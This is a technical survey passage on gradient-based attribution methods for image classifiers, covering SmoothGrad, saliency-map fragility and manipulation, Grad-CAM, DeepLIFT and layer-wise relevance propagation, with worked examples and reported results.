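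To compare methods, Kim and colleagues added pixels to an image in order of their attribution and measured the classifier's average confidence, then did the same while removing pixels. The score is the first average minus the second, so higher is better. These are the results for three classifiers on ImageNet:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.138 |
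| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for IG. Its lead was less consistent on other data. With ResNet18, Blur IG scored higher than Spectral IG on photographs of pets (0.546 against 0.521) and flowers. In a small study of text classification, Spectral IG came close to IG only when the overlap was large, which suggests that the order of components has little value for text. Kim and colleagues also stress that their mathematical argument justifies how they build the path but does not guarantee that the attributions are faithful to the model.

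Their claim that Spectral IG keeps all of IG's axioms is too strong. They prove that if rotating or reflecting an image never changes the output, the attributions rotate or reflect with it. But the original Symmetry axiom covers any two interchangeable pixels, and Spectral IG can violate it. For example, with a black baseline and a 2×2 image whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, 0), the largest component has the values 1.17 and 0.72 in the top row. The two top pixels are equally bright but follow different paths, and the first overshoots its final value. If the output is the product of these two pixels and the path introduces the components one after the other, their attributions are 0.28 and 0.72, but Symmetry requires 0.5 for each.

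*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) removes the need to choose a baseline image. It defines the absence of information as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. Starting from the photograph, it changes the pixels step by step to move the model's prediction towards that uniform prediction, and integrates the gradient of the class's logit along the way. The intermediate predictions follow the shortest path under the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions.

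This replaces one problem with another, because a model can be completely uncertain about an image that still contains the object. To discourage imperceptible changes that merely confuse the model, Martino and Tschiatschek penalise rough, speckled alterations. The path may also stop before the probabilities are equal, in which case completeness applies to the image it reached.

The reported gains depend on the measure. FRInGe beat ten other methods on five of six classifiers when the test checked whether the sizes of the attributions matched the changes in confidence as pixels were restored. On ResNet-18, FRInGe scored 0.597, Blur IG 0.577 and IG 0.443. But when only the order of the pixels mattered, Blur IG scored 0.563, FRInGe 0.492 and IG 0.415. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that this test may favour Blur IG because the test hides pixels by blurring them.

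Path methods can also differ in how they divide the output's change among the inputs at each step, as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. IG divides each change roughly in proportion to the derivatives, while Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) uses their squares. For the two-input network with a zero baseline, the derivatives 6 and −4 have squares 36 and 16, so IDGI divides the output of 2 into 1.38 and 0.62. The attributions still sum to the output, but x₂ gets a positive share even though raising it lowers the output.

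## When the gradient changes abruptly: noise, smoothing and instability

Saturation makes the gradient at an input too small. A gradient can also mislead because it changes abruptly, over distances so short that the output hardly moves. The function

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

is never more than 0.01 away from x, so its graph from 0 to 1 looks like a straight line. Its slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. The slope is 11 at x = 0 and −9 at x = 0.0031, although the function has changed by only 0.003 in between. The slope is negative at about 47 per cent of points, even though the function rises steadily at any scale a reader of the graph could see.

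The ripple's maximum slope is its height times its frequency, as it was for the wave that Srinivas and Fleuret added to the loss. Here that is 0.01 × 1000 = 10. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) calls the gradient a high-pass filter because it amplifies rapid variation more than slow variation.

A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of the input space. Where two regions meet, the output is continuous but the gradient jumps. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so the gradient of a deep network can jump in a great many places.

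### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) measured how quickly the gradient changes in networks with random starting weights. To make the effect visible, they used networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output with respect to the input at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2.

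With one hidden layer, the derivative looked like a random walk. It is the sum of the output weights of the units that are on, and moving along the line switches on one unit at a time, so neighbouring points have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivative looked like white noise, in which knowing the value at one point doesn't help predict the next. Balduzzi and colleagues call such gradients shattered.

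Counting paths through a ReLU network gives an estimate of how correlated its gradients are at two different inputs. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every ReLU along it is active. Suppose each unit is active for half of all inputs, and for both of two typical inputs a quarter of the time. With L layers, a fraction 1/2ᴸ of the paths is active for one input and 1/4ᴸ for both. The weights of different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the two gradients is the ratio of these fractions, 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

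Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay because part of the signal bypasses each ReLU. With these connections alone, the correlation is (3/4)ᴸ, which still shrinks exponentially. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using their mean and variance over the minibatch, makes the correlation shrink only in proportion to 1/√L. For 100 layers, the predicted correlation is about 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies each layer's output by 0.1 before adding the input. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in networks for CIFAR-10 photographs. Similarities between different images' gradients quickly disappeared with depth in plain networks but were still visible at 50 layers in residual ones.

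Balduzzi and colleagues analyze only untrained networks, and they expect shattering to decrease as training proceeds. Their analysis shows that nothing in the architecture makes the gradient smooth, but it doesn't show that a trained classifier's saliency map is noise.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed abrupt gradient changes in a trained image classifier. They gradually added a faint pattern of random noise to a photograph. The first and last images looked identical, and the classifier labelled every image in between correctly. Yet the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values all fluctuated strongly along the way, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole image. This result covers only one pixel in one photograph, so it illustrates the problem but does not establish how common it is.

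### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues reasoned that if the gradient fluctuates this quickly, its average over a small neighbourhood is more meaningful than its value at one point. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the n gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum of ∇f(x + εₖ), for k = 1, …, n

Each εₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel.

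As n grows, this average approaches the exact gradient of a different function. Let f_σ(x) be the average of f(x + ε) over all possible noise, which is f blurred by a Gaussian. Moving x by a small step moves every noisy copy of it by the same step. The change in the average output is therefore the average of the changes, and dividing by the length of the step gives

∇f_σ(x) = the average of ∇f(x + ε)

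The argument still holds for a ReLU network, despite its kinks, because the noise has zero probability of landing exactly on one. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states this result for networks in general. It also proves that if the absolute value of the output never exceeds F, SmoothGrad changes by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance the input moves, so doubling σ divides this limit by four.

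For the function with the ripple, blurring leaves the straight line alone and multiplies the wave by exp(−(1000σ)²/2). The slope becomes 1 + 10·exp(−(1000σ)²/2)·cos(1000x).

| Noise level σ | Range of the slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | −9 to 11 |
| 0.001 | −5.07 to 7.07 |
| 0.002 | −0.35 to 2.35 |
| 0.003 | 0.89 to 1.11 |
| 0.005 | 1.00 |

These values assume infinitely many samples. With σ = 0.005, the individual slopes still range from −9 to 11, so the average of 50 samples has a typical error of 1.0, as large as the slope being estimated. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 5,000 samples.

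For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level of 10 to 20 per cent of the difference between the image's highest and lowest pixel values. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples, each of which requires a backward pass. They compared maps for 200 images by eye, because no correct map is known, and found SmoothGrad's consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients and integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. This supports the claim that SmoothGrad's maps are easier to read, but has little bearing on whether they are more accurate.

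### What the blurring removes

SmoothGrad explains the blurred function, which can differ from the model. In the two-input network from the earlier sections, the gradient is (6, −4) where the ReLU is on and (0, −1) where it is off. At the input (1, 2), exactly on the kink, half of the noisy copies fall on each side, so SmoothGrad averages the two gradients to (3, −2.5) at any noise level. This is the blurred network's gradient at that input, but the actual network does not have this gradient anywhere. According to *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), many other methods also produce clearer maps by replacing the model, explicitly or implicitly, with a smoother one.

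Losing fine detail is harmless if the detail is irrelevant to the question, as the ripple is for someone who wants to know how f changes between 0 and 1. It is more serious if a classifier relies on a fine texture, because noise that hides the texture also removes it from the explanation, and readers cannot tell from the cleaner map that anything is missing.

The noise level σ determines which details SmoothGrad preserves. Differentiation multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency m by m, and the blur multiplies it by exp(−m²σ²/2). The product of these factors is small for very slow and very fast waves and largest at m = 1/σ. SmoothGrad thus favours patterns of a particular size that depends on σ. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) lists this dependence among the main criticisms of the method, because changing the noise level can drastically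 change the explanations.

A variant called SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the derivatives. "On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods" proves that its ranking of the inputs can change with the amount of noise. For example, suppose the output is f(x) + 3y, where f is the rippled function and y is a second input. At a point where the slope of f is zero, the squared derivatives without noise are 0 for x and 9 for y, so y appears more important. With σ = 0.005, the average square for x is 1 + 100/2 = 51, while the average for y is still 9, so x appears more important. Squaring stops the positive and negative slopes from cancelling, so the ripple that ordinary SmoothGrad removes dominates the result.

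Adding noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, half of the noisy copies give a black pixel a negative value, and the gradients from those copies are included in the average. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these out-of-range samples as a source of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps and puts their share at up to 12.6 per cent.

### Maps that change when the prediction does not

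If gradients fluctuate over short distances, two images that look the same can have very different saliency maps. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) tested this with SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, on 512 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly. The study compared each photograph's map with the map for a slightly altered copy that kept the same predicted label and nearly the same confidence. The maps were computed with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

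Random changes were enough to disturb the maps. When Ghorbani and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel at random by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three methods. By comparison, two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 photograph would share only about 2 per cent. The overall shape of the maps also did not change much, so a person looking at the bright region as a whole might reach the same conclusion before and after, but someone relying on individual pixels would not.

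Deliberately chosen changes of the same size had a much larger effect. For a photograph of a lorry, they moved the bright area of the map to a cloud above it, though the classifier still recognised the lorry. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, but these changes still affected it.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the difference between random and deliberate changes with the Hessian, taken here with respect to the input. For a small change δ to the image,

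∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

In a linear model, the Hessian H is zero, so the gradient map is the same for every input. The simplest model whose map can change is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum, g(w · x). Its gradient is g′(w · x)·w. When the input changes by a small δ, this gradient changes by a proportion of about (w · δ)·g″/g′.

The term w · δ can grow with the number of pixels. Suppose w has length 1, spread evenly over the 150,000 values of a colour photograph. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, the changes mostly cancel and w · δ is typically about ε in size. If each change is chosen to increase w · δ, the total is √150,000 × ε, or about 387ε. Larger images should therefore be more vulnerable, and the maps of the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to disturb than those of ImageNet photographs.

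In this simple model, a change that disturbs the map also disturbs the prediction, but in deeper networks a change can alter one while leaving the other almost fixed. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that most affects the map is close to perpendicular to the one that most affects the prediction.

### Curvature as the cause

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used geometry to explain why the gradient can change while the output stays constant. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it changes the gradient's direction but not the output.

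The two-input network shows this. At (0.99, 2) the ReLU is off, the output is −2 and the gradient is (0, −1). At (1.01, 2.015) the ReLU is on, the output is still −2 and the gradient is (6, −4). The two points are only 0.025 apart, but their gradients differ in direction by 56 degrees. The line of constant output in this two-dimensional example has a single corner, while the corresponding surface in a deep network has very many.

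To put a limit on the effect, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it:

softplus(t) = (1/β)·ln(1 + exp(βt))

The larger β is, the sharper the bend. They proved that if the gradient never becomes too short, its direction changes between two points of equal output by at most βC times the distance between them along the surface of equal output, where C depends on the weights. If that surface is crumpled, this distance can be much longer than the straight line between the points, which is another reason nearly identical images can have very different maps.

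Dombrowski and colleagues found that changes too small to notice could make a photograph's explanation map closely resemble the map of an unrelated photograph, so that a dog's map, for example, looked like a cat's. They tested six explanation methods on a standard classifier, VGG-16, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each method. The predicted class never changed, and the classifier's outputs typically moved by about 0.001. The results were similar for three other architectures. Someone who controls the input can therefore make an explanation show almost anything, which matters if a bank or a hospital uses the map to check the model.

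The remedy proposed by Dombrowski and colleagues follows from the factor β in the bound. They keep the original network for predictions but compute the explanation from a copy that replaces ReLU with softplus, with β around 1. In the two-input network at (1, 1), this changes the gradient from (6, −4) to about (4.39, −3.19). On the kink it gives (3, −2.5), as SmoothGrad does. The two methods are related, since Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a single ReLU unit, using softplus is equivalent to averaging over nearly Gaussian noise. For deeper networks they could show only that the maps look similar.

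Lowering β recovered the original maps of the manipulated photographs. The smoothed explanations were substantially harder to manipulate, although not impossible, even when the changes were designed to account for the smoothing. SmoothGrad gave comparable protection, but it needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while the softplus copy needs one. Both methods have the drawback of explaining a substitute for the model. The bound gives no guarantee in practice unless C is known, and C can be large.

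### Why adversarially trained models have cleaner gradients

Smoothing the explanation leaves the model as erratic as before. The alternative is to train a smoother model, and adversarial training has this effect.

The rippled function shows why. Ordinary training barely penalises the ripple, because it changes the output by at most 0.01. But if an adversary can move x from 0 to 0.001, the output changes by 0.0094 with the ripple and only 0.001 without it. Training against the worst nearby change therefore strongly penalises rapid fluctuations, which also make the gradient noisy. Other training methods discourage these fluctuations too. Srinivas and colleagues obtained similarly clear gradients on CIFAR-10 by penalising the size of the gradient, by penalising its rate of change, and by training on noisy images.

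Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, connect this smoothness to how well the gradient describes the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so it shows which features separate the classes. In a ReLU network, the gradient at an input may be perpendicular only to a plane that forms no part of the boundary. The paper proves that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the gradient at an input differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the distance to that point. The gradient is therefore a more reliable guide to the nearby boundary in a smoother model.

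Their measurements fit this account. For ImageNet classifiers, the average distance between the two gradients was 8.48 after ordinary training and between 0.41 and 2.25 after three kinds of adversarial training. Part of the drop may simply be because adversarial training also shortens gradients, and two short vectors are close together whatever their directions.

### Adding smoothing to adversarial training

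In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tested whether adversarial training makes saliency maps stable as well as clear. They trained three versions of each classifier: an ordinary one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with a smoothing block after its first block of layers. The smoothing block blurs each of the network's feature maps with a Gaussian filter, mixes the results using learned weights, and adds the mixture to the original feature maps. It is meant to suppress abrupt local variation inside the network before it reaches the gradient.

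The datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on normal images and on images altered to cause errors, then two measures of plain gradient maps. The Gini index is higher when fewer pixels account for most of the map. Relative output stability divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, so lower is better.

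| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Accuracy, altered images | Gini index | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial + smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
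| CIFAR-10, adversarial + smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette, adversarial + smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the first two datasets and by 25 on ImageNette, where smoothing lowered it by another 4. But adversarial training also made the maps sparser, and they changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images. Smoothing reduced these changes further.

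Relative output stability, however, became worse with adversarial training on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the maps can change even when the logits hardly do. But the measure divides by the change in the logits, and adversarial training makes that change smaller, so the ratio can rise even if the maps are steadier. The better results under random noise suggest that the smaller change in the logits is at least part of the reason. Smoothing reversed most of the decline on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10, and stability was never better than with ordinary training.

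Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps for 20 images without knowing which model each came from. The students rated how far they agreed that they trusted the model's classification, on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. When shown the three maps side by side, 58 per cent chose the smoothed model's map as the easiest to understand. The images came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the ordinary model is the most accurate of the three by about 10 points. The students therefore trusted the most accurate model least, which suggests that a clean map can increase trust without good reason.

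The method also requires retraining, so it cannot explain a model already in use. The experiments covered only convolutional networks on small datasets. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, may behave differently because standard attention layers have no fixed limit on how fast their output can change, as "Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad" notes.

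### A faulty explanation or an erratic model

Noisy and unstable maps could mean that the gradient explains the model badly, or that it accurately explains an erratic model. Smilkov and colleagues left the question open when they introduced SmoothGrad. Ghorbani and colleagues favour the second view. In their experiments, each map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at its own image, and the maps for the two images differ because that sensitivity differs.

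The accuracy figures in the table support them. On ImageNette, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3 to 1.6 per cent on images altered to cause errors, although adversarial training on that dataset allowed each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range. A model whose predictions depend this much on tiny changes has large and irregular sensitivities, and a smooth map of them would hide a real weakness.

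But people rarely look at a saliency map to learn about tiny changes, and a correct gradient can predict the effect of larger changes very poorly. At x = 0, the rippled function has a slope of 11 and a blurred slope of 1. For a step of 0.0001, the function rises by 0.0011, as the slope of 11 predicts, while the blurred slope's prediction is too small by a factor of 11. For a step of 0.1, the function rises by 0.095, which is close to the blurred slope's prediction of 0.1 and far from the ordinary slope's prediction of 1.1.

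Sarpong and Commey similarly describe the choice as one between accuracy at a point and accuracy averaged over a neighbourhood. They cite a result by Yeh and colleagues that, for a given range of input changes, the attributions that best predict the resulting output changes are a kind of smoothed gradient. Smoothing can therefore make an explanation more accurate as well as more stable, provided the amount of smoothing matches the size of the input changes the reader is considering.

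The noise level therefore affects what the gradient measures, and varying it can be more informative than choosing a single value. In the example, the slope at x = 0 falls from 11 to 1 as σ rises from 0 to 0.005, so most of the sensitivity comes from a pattern only a few thousandths wide. In a gradient map of a photograph, a region that stays bright at every noise level reflects a broad trend in the output, while one that fades as the noise increases reflects fine detail, to which the model may still be sensitive.

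## Methods that alter the backward pass

The methods in the previous sections use true gradients, either of the model or of a smoothed version of it. Several other methods run a backward pass but replace the chain rule at some layers, so their results are not gradients and don't measure how fast the network's output changes with each input. But some of them produce much sharper images than a saliency map, and others assign importance to features whose gradient is zero.

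### Three rules for a ReLU

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that shows how strongly each part of the image matches the filter. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the earliest method that alters the backward pass, the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which is meant to show what pattern in an image caused a particular activation. It starts from that activation and runs the layers in reverse, down to the pixels. At a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest activation in each small area, it returns the signal to the position of the maximum. At a ReLU, it sets negative values to zero, because activations after a ReLU are never negative. At a convolutional layer, it applies the same filters, flipped.

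Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that this procedure matches backpropagation everywhere except at the ReLU. Backpropagation blocks the signal where the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks it where the signal itself is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules in guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal in either case. Let z be the ReLU's input in the forward pass and R the signal that arrives from the layer above. The ReLU then passes on:

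- backpropagation: R if z > 0, otherwise 0
- deconvnet: R if R > 0, otherwise 0
- guided backpropagation: R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

The table applies the rules to a layer of four ReLUs:

| Unit | z | R | Backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

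Only backpropagation keeps the −6 at unit C, where the negative sign means that raising the unit's activation would lower the output. The deconvnet passes 5 through unit B, although the unit is off and small changes to its input have no effect.

Discarding negative signals can hide a feature completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, −1). The backward signal that reaches the ReLU around x₂ is never positive, so the deconvnet and guided backpropagation attribute zero to x₂ at every input, even where raising x₂ lowers the output.

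The deconvnet worked for its original purpose of showing what a filter responds to, which is different from explaining why a network chose a class. Its pictures of the second layer of a leading classifier showed artefacts, which Zeiler and Fergus traced to first-layer filters that moved in steps of four pixels. Using smaller filters and steps of two pixels removed the artefacts and improved accuracy.

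### Why guided backpropagation gives sharp pictures

Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner pictures than a saliency map, but the pictures hardly change when the user selects a different class. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that both effects occur because guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

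Their proof concerns a network with random weights and one convolutional layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of the filters' responses to small patches of the image. For a patch y, guided backpropagation computes

the sum of max(Vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ, over all filters wᵢ with wᵢ · y > 0

where Vᵢ is the weight that connects filter i's response to the chosen logit. The filters point in random directions, but the sum includes only those that respond to the patch, which all lie on the patch's side. Their components at right angles to the patch cancel on average, so the sum points in the direction of the patch. The factors max(Vᵢ, 0) are never negative, so they don't disturb this. The result is approximately the patch itself, up to a scale factor, and the patches together form the image. Another class has different weights Vᵢ, but their positive parts have the same average, so the picture stays the same.

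With the ordinary gradient, Vᵢ is negative as often as positive, so the terms cancel and leave only noise. Given an image of a cat, an untrained network therefore produces a noisy saliency map, but guided backpropagation through the same network produces a recognisable picture of the cat.

The reconstruction must average over enough filters, and smaller patches need fewer. For colour patches of 3 by 3 pixels, about a thousand filters bring the error below 0.1. In an experiment, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a better picture than a network with 70,000 hidden units but no local filters. The deconvnet produces noise in the simple network because its sum includes filters that do not respond to the patch. Adding max-pooling, which mostly selects units with a positive response, made the deconvnet's pictures recognisable too.

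The theory is less complete for trained networks. Trained filters respond mainly to patches with features such as edges, so guided backpropagation reconstructs those patches and drops the rest. Nie and colleagues argue that the reconstruction changes little with the class because the weights into different units of a later layer have similar distributions, but they illustrate this with only two units of the classifier VGG-16.

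Their experiments are more convincing. They compared the maps for two randomly chosen logits on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and the maps differed much more with the plain gradient than with guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. Giving the last layers random weights also barely changed the guided backpropagation map, an early example of the randomisation tests that researchers later applied to many methods. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby". The plain gradient map changed greatly, while the other two hardly changed. This is weaker evidence that plain gradient maps follow the class, because Ghorbani and colleagues had found that these maps also change when the label stays the same.

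### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM gives up sharpness to get a picture that depends on the class. It uses the ordinary gradient but stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last such layer because its activations respond to object parts and still have positions in the image, which the fully connected layers after it discard. The procedure has five steps:

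1. Choose a class c and compute the gradient of its logit with respect to every activation in the layer's feature maps A¹, …, Aᴷ.
2. Average the derivatives over all positions in each map. This gives one weight αₖ per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results: α₁A¹ + … + α_K Aᴷ.
4. Apply ReLU to the sum.
5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image by interpolation.

Suppose one feature map has rows (4, 2) and (0, 0) and an average derivative of 0.5, and another has rows (0, 4) and (4, 0) and an average derivative of −0.25. Their weighted sum has rows (2, 0) and (−1, 0). ReLU sets the −1 to zero, so only the 2 in the top left corner remains. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative regions probably belong to other classes, and because the heatmaps located objects less accurately without it.

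The heatmap is coarse because the feature maps are coarse. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so the heatmap has one value for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. Interpolating between these values adds no information. The heatmap is specific to the class because the weights come from the unaltered gradient of that class's logit. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, changing the class from cat to dog moves the bright area from the cat to the dog.

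The averaging in step 2 loses no information if the network itself averages each feature map and computes the logits as weighted sums of the averages. All positions in a map then have the same derivative, and Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap as CAM, an earlier method for such networks. In other networks, averaging can remove an important map from the explanation. For example, if the derivative is +1 in the left half of a map and −1 in the right half, the map's weight is zero.

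Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a flaw in a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the classifier misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training images, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Adding images of female doctors and male nurses to the training set raised accuracy from 82 to 90 per cent on a more balanced test set.

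A heatmap can highlight the right object even when the model does not predict that object's class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 labelled it an airliner with more than 99.99 per cent confidence, and Grad-CAM still located both animals. They present this as robustness, but a reader who saw only the heatmap for "dog" would not know that the model gave that class almost no probability.

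Guided Grad-CAM adds detail to the enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap by multiplying it by the guided backpropagation picture. In one study, 43 people saw explanations for images that contained two kinds of object and had to decide which object each explanation was for. They were right 44 per cent of the time with guided backpropagation, which is no better than guessing, and 61 per cent with Guided Grad-CAM. The combination therefore conveys some information about the class, but the result of Nie and colleagues implies that its fine detail comes largely from the photograph, so a cat's stripes in the picture are weak evidence that the model relied on them.

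### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT addresses saturation instead of sharpness. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, replace the slope of each ReLU with a finite difference. The software runs both the input and a baseline through the network. If a ReLU receives z for the input and z′ for the baseline, the method's Rescale rule uses the multiplier

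m = (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′)) / (z − z′)

For linear layers, the multipliers are the weights. The backward pass combines multipliers just as the chain rule combines derivatives, and a feature's contribution is its total multiplier times its change from the baseline.

In the saturated example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from 0 to 2 lowers the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so m is 0.5. The two minus signs cancel, so x contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1, although the gradient at x = 2 is zero. For the two-input network with a bias of −0.5, the contributions at (1, 1) are (3, −2.5). Both results match those from integrated gradients, but each takes one backward pass instead of dozens.

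DeepLIFT's use of finite differences also avoids some sudden jumps in attribution. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient × input jumps from 0 to 10 as x passes 10, while the output barely changes. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's contribution equals the output, so it rises gradually from zero.

For min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately to approximate the Shapley value. At (1, 3), RevealCancel gives each input a credit of 0.5.

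### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output itself, called its relevance, and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same from layer to layer. In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they add to its sum:

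Rᵢ = the sum over j of Rⱼ · xᵢwᵢⱼ / (x₁w₁ⱼ + … + xₙwₙⱼ)

At (1, 1), the original two-input network outputs 2, with 3 coming from the ReLU and −1 directly from x₂. The ReLU therefore has a relevance of 3. Its input is 1, the sum of 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so x₁ receives 3 × 2/1 = 6 and x₂ receives 3 × (−1)/1 = −3. Adding the direct −1 to x₂'s share gives attributions of (6, −4), which sum to the output of 2.

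Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, including conservation, that many rules can satisfy, and they warn that not every solution is meaningful. The z⁺ rule, for example, divides relevance only among inputs that contribute positively. In the same network, it gives (2, 0), which also sums to 2 but does not show that x₂ lowers the output.

The basic rule is unstable when the sum in its denominator is close to zero, so the ε rule adds a small number to that sum. The γ rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Sarpong and Commey report that using different rules in different layers gives attributions that match the model's behaviour better than any single rule. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) derives exact conservation only for layers without biases.

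### When the methods coincide

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and LRP with the ε rule differ from gradient × input in only two places. If φ is the network's nonlinear function, the differences are:

| Method | Factor in place of the slope | Final multiplication by |
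|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | φ′(z), the slope itself | x |
| LRP, ε rule | φ(z)/z | x |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (φ(z) − φ(z′))/(z − z′) | x − x′ |

For a ReLU, φ(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. This form of LRP is therefore the same as gradient × input if all the nonlinear functions are ReLUs and ε is negligible. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by a different method. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives the same result as the ε rule if the network has no biases and φ(0) = 0, because every z′ is then zero. In a ReLU network without biases, all three methods, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline, give identical attributions.

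In a ReLU network, LRP with the ε rule gives the gradient times the input. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that LRP does not suffer from shattered gradients because it does not rely on gradients. That cannot be true of the ε rule in such a network, but it may be true of other rules.

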